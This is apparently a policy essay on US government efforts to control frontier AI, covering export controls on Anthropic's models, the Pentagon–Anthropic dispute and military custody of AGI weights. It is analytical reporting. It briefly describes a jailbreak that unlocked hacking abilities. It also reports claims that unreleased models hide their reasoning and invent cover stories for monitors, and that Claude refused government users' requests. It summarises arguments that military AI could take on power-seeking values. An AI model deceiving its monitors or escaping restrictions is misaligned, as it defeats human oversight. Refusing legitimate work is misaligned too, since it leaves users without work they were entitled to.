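### Compulsory reporting, 2023 to 2025

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president put defence needs ahead of civilian ones and demand information from industry. President Joe Biden used the power to demand information in an October 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). Any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, a level no known model had then reached, had to give the Commerce Department its safety test results and explain how it protected the model's weights. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The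 order gave officials no say over whether companies released their models.

Trump revoked the compulsory reporting requirement on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It had lasted less than 15 months. Some companies continued to let the Commerce Department test their models voluntarily. The department later announced on its website that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in allowing these tests. It soon took the page down, which The Cairo Review attributes to the sensitivity of the issue.

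### Military and intelligence use

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that described military AI as a race. He wanted the armed forces to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. The strategy bound the Pentagon's own staff, so a company could still refuse the terms, but it would lose the Pentagon's business. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk.

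The NSA continued to use Anthropic's Mythos model. According to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), senior NSA officials argued that finding and fixing weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be much harder without it. They were also testing whether it could break into highly protected foreign networks. A recently departed official said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament". Since the foreign networks reportedly include Chinese ones, this is one of the clearest cases of a model being used for intelligence work because of the US–China rivalry.

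Using a model is different from controlling it, however, and nothing in these reports suggests that the NSA could stop Anthropic from changing Mythos or selling it to others. The government had tried to punish Anthropic and found that it needed the company's product. This gave Anthropic some bargaining power, but it also gave officials a reason to prevent any company from putting them in that position again.

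### Thirty days of early access

Trump planned to sign an order on testing frontier models on 21 May, but called off the signing hours beforehand. He said the US was ahead of China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", as binarybreakaway (2026) recounts in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) notes that his former AI czar, David Sacks, had reportedly raised concerns. Trump signed a weaker version without a ceremony less than two weeks later, according to O'Brien (2026) in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*.

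The signed order, published in the Federal Register (2026) as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is the basis of the voluntary NSA framework. The NSA uses a secret benchmark to measure a model's hacking ability. If a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model", the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so officials have a small say in who gets a model first, but only if the developer agrees. The order also states that the scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing.

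The Congressional Research Service identifies several weaknesses. A major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. Storing sensitive details about many models on federal computers would also create an attractive target for spies. Because the test measures hacking ability, a model very good at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking could escape review.

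The order refers to theft by "adversaries" and to American "AI dominance", but it does not name China. Most of its provisions are about repairing software and protecting networks. It directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can share newly discovered flaws.

### A memorandum against dependence on companies

Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which goes further towards integrating AI into operations. It directs agencies to make frontier models available to national security staff "without delay" and to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

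Under such a contract, a company that wanted to update a model used for military planning so that it refused more requests would first have to tell the government and get its approval. The government could enforce this most reliably by running its own copy on computers the company could not access. The memorandum does not require that, but it gives the armed forces a reason to seek custody of the weights.

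Other provisions would bring developers and agencies closer together. Officials were to plan high-security computing centres, help willing companies vet their staff and protect their data centres, and set up a reserve of outside AI experts. These measures resemble parts of Aschenbrenner's project, but they would not create a unified programme to build AGI.

The memorandum binds agencies and affects companies only through their government contracts, so a company with none would be largely unaffected. If a company repeatedly shows a "pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the policy, agencies must end its contracts and subcontracts as far as the law allows. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time, which could let the NSA keep a model that the Pentagon wanted to ban. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects agencies to turn the policy into contract requirements.

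This document emphasizes rivalry much more than the order on early access does. Its stated aim is "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", although it does not name China either. "Advantage" seems to mean better equipment and faster adoption, since the document defines AI in the ordinary legal sense and does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

### The restriction of Claude Fable 5

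On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, with safeguards intended to prevent its use for hacking. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because, Fortune (2026) reported, it had no effective way to check its users' nationality. Fortune described this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

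Amazon, whose cloud business hosts Anthropic's models, had warned officials about a jailbreak, a way to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as little more than asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

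Officials thought the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy experts, one official told Politico that the government had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and had used export controls only as "a last resort". Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Since the government did not publish its evidence, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it overreacted. The agency in charge of export controls did not hold a formal review with other departments. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the law did not require one, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

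The official explanation mentioned China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a copy of the letter that Reuters saw and Dawn described. But the order applied equally to users in Britain and Japan, and officials acted because of the jailbreak, not any known Chinese operation. The Cairo Review describes Chinese access to Mythos as an unlikely primary cause. Rivalry with China made the flaw seem more serious, but it probably did not start the dispute.

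The Commerce Department withdrew the restriction on 30 June. By then Anthropic had agreed to steps that would make Fable 5's hacking abilities harder to misuse, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). According to Fortune, Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. The administration had imposed the licence requirement under a different law ten days after signing an order that ruled out compulsory licensing under its own scheme, and it used the requirement to obtain changes.

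The episode also showed that nobody in the government was clearly in charge. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) observed that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic as too dangerous for government use, while the Commerce Department now treated its models as too dangerous for foreigners. The NSA was using one of those models. The Cairo Review expects such confusion to produce demands for a formal review process with clearer authority. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent procedure.

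### From voluntary testing to expected cooperation

After the Fable 5 restriction, companies had reason to doubt that cooperation was voluntary. In early August the administration called in executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. It told them it would review new models to make sure nobody could use them to build biological weapons, or to break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. The review exempted open models, including many Chinese ones. One executive complained that the exemption made no sense because open models can be just as dangerous.

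Lawmakers called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the government to publish its review procedure so that Congress could see it before writing laws. Keeping the procedure secret may help prevent hackers from learning what officials look for, but it also makes it harder to tell whether officials treat every company alike.

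In early June, according to the Cairo Review, Trump also raised the possibility of the government taking stakes in leading AI companies. A stake would give the government a share of the profits, and perhaps some votes, but not necessarily control. Its 2025 deal with the chipmaker Intel gave it almost 10% of the company but no seat on the board. A similar stake in an AI developer would give officials less say over a new model than the Commerce Department had over Fable 5.

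On 29 September Trump signed an order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in federal documents but gave no agency new power over companies. The same day OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding", and describes it as a response to a run of AI safety failures. The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It also mentions future laws or regulations, which leaves room for stricter rules. Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

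In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The Pentagon does not issue export licences, so he would need the Commerce Department or the president to act. But after what had happened to Anthropic, companies could not assume he was bluffing. His threat created no legal duty, but it could give officials informal influence over releases if companies changed their plans to avoid similar treatment.

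Michael is also a vice chair of the task force that follows the accord. The task force adopted a charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), and agreed dates with the companies on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review their compliance.

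These promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This safety aim has little to do with China. However, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, chairs the task force and will therefore help decide whether the companies have done enough.

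### How much of this is about China?

Rivalry best explains the Pentagon's strategy, the NSA's use of Mythos and the June memorandum, which are all about getting models into military and intelligence work quickly. Fear of accidents and misuse better explains the 2023 reporting rules, early testing, the August review and the accord. Procurement is another motive, since a military that buys software wants to know that it will keep working, whether or not it has a rival.

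Rivalry with China has sometimes led the government to reject stronger control. Trump cited the US lead over China when he refused to sign the May order. When more than 1,300 AI workers called for slower development, some officials answered, "What about China?" These officials believed the United States was about six months ahead and feared losing that lead.

So far, fear of China has pushed the government more towards using AI than towards restricting it. This supports only part of the argument that belief in AGI leads to military control. Officials want assured access and protection from spies, but they have mostly left companies to decide what to build and when to release it. They might change their minds if they believed that an American company was about to trigger an intelligence explosion, or that China could steal the result.

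### What the law lets the government compel

The Defense Production Act is the broadest existing tool. A future president could use it to bring back compulsory reporting, or to put the government's orders ahead of other customers'. Putting its orders first would not give the government ownership of the computers or the model.

It is less clear whether the government could use the Act to obtain a model without its safeguards. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier can reject a priority order if it does not normally supply the item or if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. An AI company could argue that it has never sold a model without safeguards. The government could reply that removing a filter is a small change to an existing product.

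Export controls work faster. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Fable 5 order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such notices to companies that sell chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, but applying one to every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. The Act also exempts the department's decisions from most ordinary court review, which makes them hard to challenge quickly.

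Export controls do not stop a company from serving American citizens. The Fable 5 order shut down the model in the United States only because Anthropic could not tell citizens from foreigners. If developers start verifying citizenship, they would still lose their foreign customers and many of their researchers under a similar order, but they could keep a model running in the United States. The controls also give the government no right to use a model or hold its weights.

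Seizure would be much harder to justify in court. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, saying the armed forces could not do without steel. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because neither the Constitution nor any law gave him that power. In 1947, Congress had considered allowing seizures to settle strikes and decided against it.

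Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual guide in such cases. In his view, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when the president acts against its wishes. The Fable 5 order would be fairly strong by this test if the export law covers it. An order to seize Anthropic simply because AGI was vital to national security would look much more like Truman's.

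Congress could authorise a seizure, but the Constitution would require fair payment. Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking funds in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If OpenAI's researchers left, the government could also end up with a very expensive company that could not build its next model.

The steel case would protect an AI company less than it protected the mills. The government held the mills for almost eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled, then gave them back. If officials copied a company's weights during a similar seizure, a court could order them to delete every copy, but it would be hard to prove that they had done so. In an intelligence explosion, eight weeks might also be long enough for the government to get most of what it wanted.

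At least two proposals in Congress mention nationalization. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing. The department would also have to draw up options for managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn uses the same phrase. The Cairo Review treats her draft as a sign of contingency planning. That seems right, since asking officials to study nationalization does not give the president the power to take over companies, which Truman lacked when he seized the steel mills in 1952.

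## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to let it use the company's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit two uses, and the government responded by trying to cut the company off from all federal business. The dispute is the clearest test so far of whether a developer can limit what armed forces do with its AI. Two courts have disagreed about why the government acted, and the case was still open in late November.

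### What Claude was already doing for the military

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version for national security staff. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Much of the public evidence about this work comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits.

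Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. But the terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI could pick a target and fire on it without a person deciding.

Both limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not read the military's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. If an official had used Claude Gov to compile files on thousands of Americans, Anthropic would probably have found out only if someone told it.

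### The demand and the failed talks

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. From December to early March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

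Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold many separate records about each citizen but never have had the staff to combine them for the whole population. Better models could remove the objection about reliability but would make the one about surveillance more serious.

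Michael later described two events that had worried him. He said at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. In a conversation with a Pentagon software supplier, an Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

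On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

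Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred a company that made army boots from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

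### Two laws and two designations

Hegseth used two laws that let him exclude suppliers whose technology could endanger government systems. One is section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which Congress passed as part of a defence bill for 2011. The other is section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
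| Danger it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate information technology to disrupt or deny its use |
| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude the supplier from work on national security systems | Refuse the supplier contracts, and bar contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon |
| Warning to the supplier | The law does not require one beforehand | Required beforehand, unless the need is urgent |
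| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Outcome so far | Lin struck down the designation on 27 August | The appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September |

Under either law, the secretary must first find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The government later conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

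### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin had temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public statements, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused section 3252. She wrote that the law targets covert sabotage, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

The Pentagon's technical case had also narrowed during the lawsuit. On 17 March, Michael said Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from future updates. But the Pentagon decides when to install a new model, and it and its cloud providers test each one first. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, which it based partly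 on the company's behaviour "through the press".

Lin also found procedural faults. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while negotiating with the company. His four-page memo is dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the result. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, although the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude, and Amodei had offered to help it switch to another supplier.

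### Why the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the military had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had refused government users' requests more than once. This, along with the argument over the military operation, left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas raised the prospect of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly and thus causing important military operations to fail".

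This fear is reasonable, but dropping the two contract limits would not have removed it, because a contract does not change how a model behaves. The fear also applies to other companies' models. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. If that were enough to justify excluding a company, the Pentagon could exclude any AI developer. In the one case of refusals that Lin describes, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

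Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the law did not authorise the designation, so she did not need to decide whether it also violated Anthropic's freedom of speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). At the hearing, she had called the Pentagon's actions a "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026).

### Was it the refusal or the publicity?

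The two courts applied different definitions of a supply-chain risk and also disagreed about the government's motive. Katsas pointed out that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a large contract even though the company had argued for limits on AI since its founding. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei called for limits on AI weapons in his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. It acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term, so Katsas concluded that the refusal was the reason.

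Lin replied, in effect, that the limits were not new either. They had been in Anthropic's terms for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave the company security clearances. In her view, the change in February was that the argument became public. Michael's memo supports her because it describes the risk as growing when Anthropic took a hostile tone in the press, but it also cites the contract terms.

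The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because Amodei refused and went public in the same statement. The scale of the response is better evidence, since a military that only wanted a reliable supplier had no need to stop the Treasury from using Claude or to bar its contractors from dealing with the company. Lin's explanation therefore fits the wider bans better, while Katsas's is more plausible for the narrower exclusion from Pentagon systems.

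### How both rulings can stand

The rulings cover different orders under different laws, and an appeals court in Washington does not bind a trial judge in California. Lin's decision removed the section 3252 designation and blocked the bans covering other agencies and contractors' private dealings. The Washington decision left the section 4713 designation in force. An aircraft maker can therefore use Claude to design airliners, for example, but the Pentagon can forbid it from using Claude to work on a fighter.

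On 13 October, Anthropic asked the Washington court to rehear the case, if necessary with all its judges. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when nobody has shown hostility or a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government has also appealed against Lin's temporary order of March. That appeal was on hold until the Washington court ruled,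 so a second appeals court may also consider the same events.

### The order to contractors

The Pentagon has had trouble enforcing its ban. On 5 March its chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from all military systems within 180 days, by 1 September. In mid-July the Air Force warned many of the largest military contractors in writing that they could lose all their Pentagon business if their software for weapons and control systems still contained Anthropic products on that date. Within a month the contractors learned that they could ignore the instruction for now, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*.

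A likely reason for this reversal is that the military found Anthropic's products hard to replace. Neither final ruling can explain it, because both came later. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was still using Mythos. Contractors would also have had to find every tool in which a supplier had used Claude, perhaps including code that Claude had written. Because the suspension was temporary, contractors still had reason to avoid Anthropic in new projects.

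### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns and would never have a veto. His January strategy required "any lawful use" terms, so the other suppliers had presumably accepted them or were about to. A Pentagon official said in August that the military had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release.

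OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but Sam Altman said the agreement included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and a requirement that humans be responsible for the use of force. He said existing law and policy already reflected both principles. In a memo to his staff that soon leaked, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's "safety layer" as "safety theater".

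The two companies stated similar aims and differed mainly over who decides a doubtful case. Suppose the Pentagon bought location data on millions of Americans from advertisers and wanted to analyse it. If its lawyers considered this lawful, a developer whose contract allowed all lawful uses would have little ground to object, whereas Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance whatever the lawyers concluded.

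### Who should decide?

The best argument for the government is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he thinks it cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". A commander whose ship is under drone attack cannot wait for a company to approve an exception. And if each supplier added its own moral rules, officers would have to remember which rules applied to which weapon.

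On the other side, a manufacturer often knows best where its product fails. An engine maker that refused to let the air force run an engine beyond its tested temperature would be doing its job, and Anthropic makes the same argument about using Claude in autonomous weapons. The argument about surveillance concerns citizens' rights rather than reliability. Elected governments can violate those rights too, and a company need not help with something it considers a violation just because no court has forbidden it yet.

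A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News. If that was true, Anthropic's limits would have barely restricted the military, and the dispute was mostly about who had the final say.

The two positions are closer than the insults suggest. Thayer accepts that a company may decline to sell, and Lin accepts that the Pentagon may buy from whomever it likes. They disagree about whether the government may punish a refusal with more than the loss of the contract. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. Few companies could afford to refuse under that threat. Lin's ruling reduces it considerably, but the Washington ruling still allows the Pentagon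 to exclude a company from both the Pentagon's own work and its contractors' military work.

### How much did China matter?

Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned China when they announced the measures. They complained about "woke" politics, arrogance and a company trying to dictate to the military. In April, the Washington court cited the war with Iran when it refused to suspend the designation.

Rivalry with China still had some influence, since the strategy behind Hegseth's demand treated military AI as a race. But fear of falling behind made the best models more valuable to the Pentagon, which helped Anthropic keep the NSA as a user. A government concerned only with staying ahead of China would have been unlikely to ban one of its best models. Hegseth either thought other companies' models were good enough or cared more about his authority over suppliers.

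The dispute is weak evidence about what would happen with AGI. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on models that Anthropic already supplied, and did not demand custody of the weights or control over the company's next release. It could also do without Anthropic's cooperation because OpenAI and Google were willing to sell. If only one company had AGI, the government could not turn to a competitor, and Hegseth's other threat, to compel the company to supply its model, would become much more attractive.

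## What military or intelligence custody would change

If the US government obtained an AGI's weights, the effects would depend on which agency kept them. The custodian would guard the model from spies, choose its users, decide who could inspect it, and stop it if something went wrong. Four kinds of custodian would tend to do these jobs differently.

| Custodian | Protection from theft | Care over safety | Outside scrutiny | Risk that a few people seize power |
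|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Weakest against foreign spies | Delay costs it customers | Journalists, courts and customers, but managers choose what to show them | Executives could hide loyalties in the model, but have no army |
| Civilian agency | Strong at guarded sites such as the Energy Department's weapons laboratories | Good if another body checks its work | Congress, auditors and courts, within secrecy rules | Lower, because someone else commands the troops |
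| Armed forces | Strict vetting and guarded sites | Careful testing, but commanders want the system in service | A few congressional committees and the Pentagon's inspector general | High, because one chain of command would control both the AI and the weapons |
| Intelligence agency | Best at catching spies, but has lost secrets of its own | Likely to keep dangerous abilities for its own use | Least, mainly a few lawmakers and a secret court | High, because few people would know what the model could do |

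A military custodian can be very careful, at least when a mistake would hurt its own crews. The US Navy, for example, says it has run nuclear reactors since the 1950s without a reactor accident.

### Models that companies may never release

Companies hold the best models today, and some of their staff doubt the companies can handle what they are building. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. These people said the unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones, and that staff have found them difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders want to keep future models inside the companies, while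 others want to stop training new ones. Several fear executives will put profits ahead of safety.

The sources are anonymous, and people worried enough to talk to a reporter may not be typical. But if companies do keep their best models to themselves, a government that controls only releases will have no say over them. A few executives could have sole use of systems that nobody outside the companies had tested. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay its releases.

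### The case for state custody

Governments can vet and watch people in ways that companies cannot. An intelligence agency can check a researcher's foreign contacts against intercepted messages, and prosecutors can charge anyone who takes classified files home. The agency's counter-intelligence officers might also learn of a spy from their own sources in Beijing. Harris and Harris point out that Chinese spies are free to break into American laboratories while US agencies are not, so Beijing may at times know more about OpenAI's newest work than Washington does.

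But government secrets also leak. In 2015 US officials found that hackers they suspected of working for China had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people, including applicants for security clearances. The NSA lost a collection of hacking tools, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in 2017. North Korean hackers used one of the tools in WannaCry, a program that locked computers in British hospitals and around the world. If the NSA held a model that could write thousands of such tools, it might lose that too.

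A public official running an AGI project would answer to more people than a company's chief executive does. Inspectors general can demand an agency's records, and the Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes for Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, thinks both could help oversee a state-run project, but doubts they have the technical skill to judge its safety. They may also lack protection from the president. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night, including the Pentagon's.

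State control could also make it easier to slow down AI development. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes. A government that had absorbed all the American developers could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it without losing customers. Custody alone would not achieve this, because the companies would still compete even if the Pentagon had a copy of every model.

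### Public ownership as a restraint on companies

Some people want the state to take over AI companies because they distrust the owners, not because they fear China. Spencer Ackerman (2026), a left-wing journalist who covers national security, would seize the companies and pay their owners nothing. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he calls it a "sovereignty question" whether the public or a few very rich men control a technology that might kill everyone. He also objects to a bill Anthropic supports. By his account, the bill would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage.

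In *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, a November 2025 essay in his newsletter Forever Wars, Ackerman proposed using the Defense Production Act but conceded that it might not permit outright nationalization. Congress let the president's power to requisition property under the Act lapse in 1953. Ackerman suggested restoring that power, or waiting until an AI bubble burst and then imposing contracts at almost confiscatory prices on companies that needed rescue. Even the lapsed power required the government to pay for what it took, as the Constitution does.

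Ackerman's plan might also give the model to the wrong custodian. In the earlier essay, the military has "operational control" of the data centres while the owners fight in court. Ackerman objects to AI companies embedding themselves in the "Security State", yet his plan would give the armed forces custody first and leave civilian control for later.

Schneier and Sanders (2026) make a more conditional case in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that publicly owned models could serve democratic values instead of corporate profits, and cite the US government's long record of supporting technologies such as space flight and telecommunications. Investors have not rejected Anthropic, which has since gone public. Under either plan, an official would replace a chief executive, so the benefit would depend on who appointed that official and who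 could overrule them.

### Secrecy and military aims

Moving a model to the armed forces or an intelligence agency would hide its failures as well as its weights, so a mistake in a secret AGI project could last for years. From 2006, for example, a secret court allowed the NSA to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public did not learn of this until Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked it in 2013. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it.

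Developers also need to hear about each other's accidents to learn from them. The hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents affected another company, Hugging Face, so outsiders found out. If a model escaped its restrictions on a classified network, the few people who knew might not be allowed to warn anyone else. Companies can be secretive too. Harris and Harris heard that some laboratories use their policy teams to filter what officials learn. They recommend that a state project's overseers talk directly to its researchers.

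Military work might also change the AI itself. Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that a superintelligence built in a defence setting would develop faster than its competitors but have distorted values.

One argument is that an AI would improve faster with its makers' help than by rebelling against them. A rebellious AI would have to escape while improving itself. An AI whose makers wanted it to gain power could concentrate on improving, and they would help whenever it got stuck. Armed forces are the most likely to want such an AI, so military projects would tend to win.

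Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI's values can change when means replace ends. An AI that had built up an arsenal would find force an easy and well-tested answer to new problems, and could always imagine another enemy to prepare for. They compare this to the Soviet Union, which promised workers a better life and spent an enormous share of its resources on arms. They add that anyone willing to launch such a dangerous system is probably unusually fond of risk and power, so even an AI that served its makers faithfully would have dangerous goals.

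The prediction about speed has not come true so far. Private companies lead the field, and the Pentagon adapts models they trained for general use. The concern about values is harder to dismiss, because a military with its own copy of the weights could retrain the model to refuse fewer orders. It could then keep whichever version did best in war games, and nobody outside the military would know what else had changed in the model.

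### How AI could help a few people seize power

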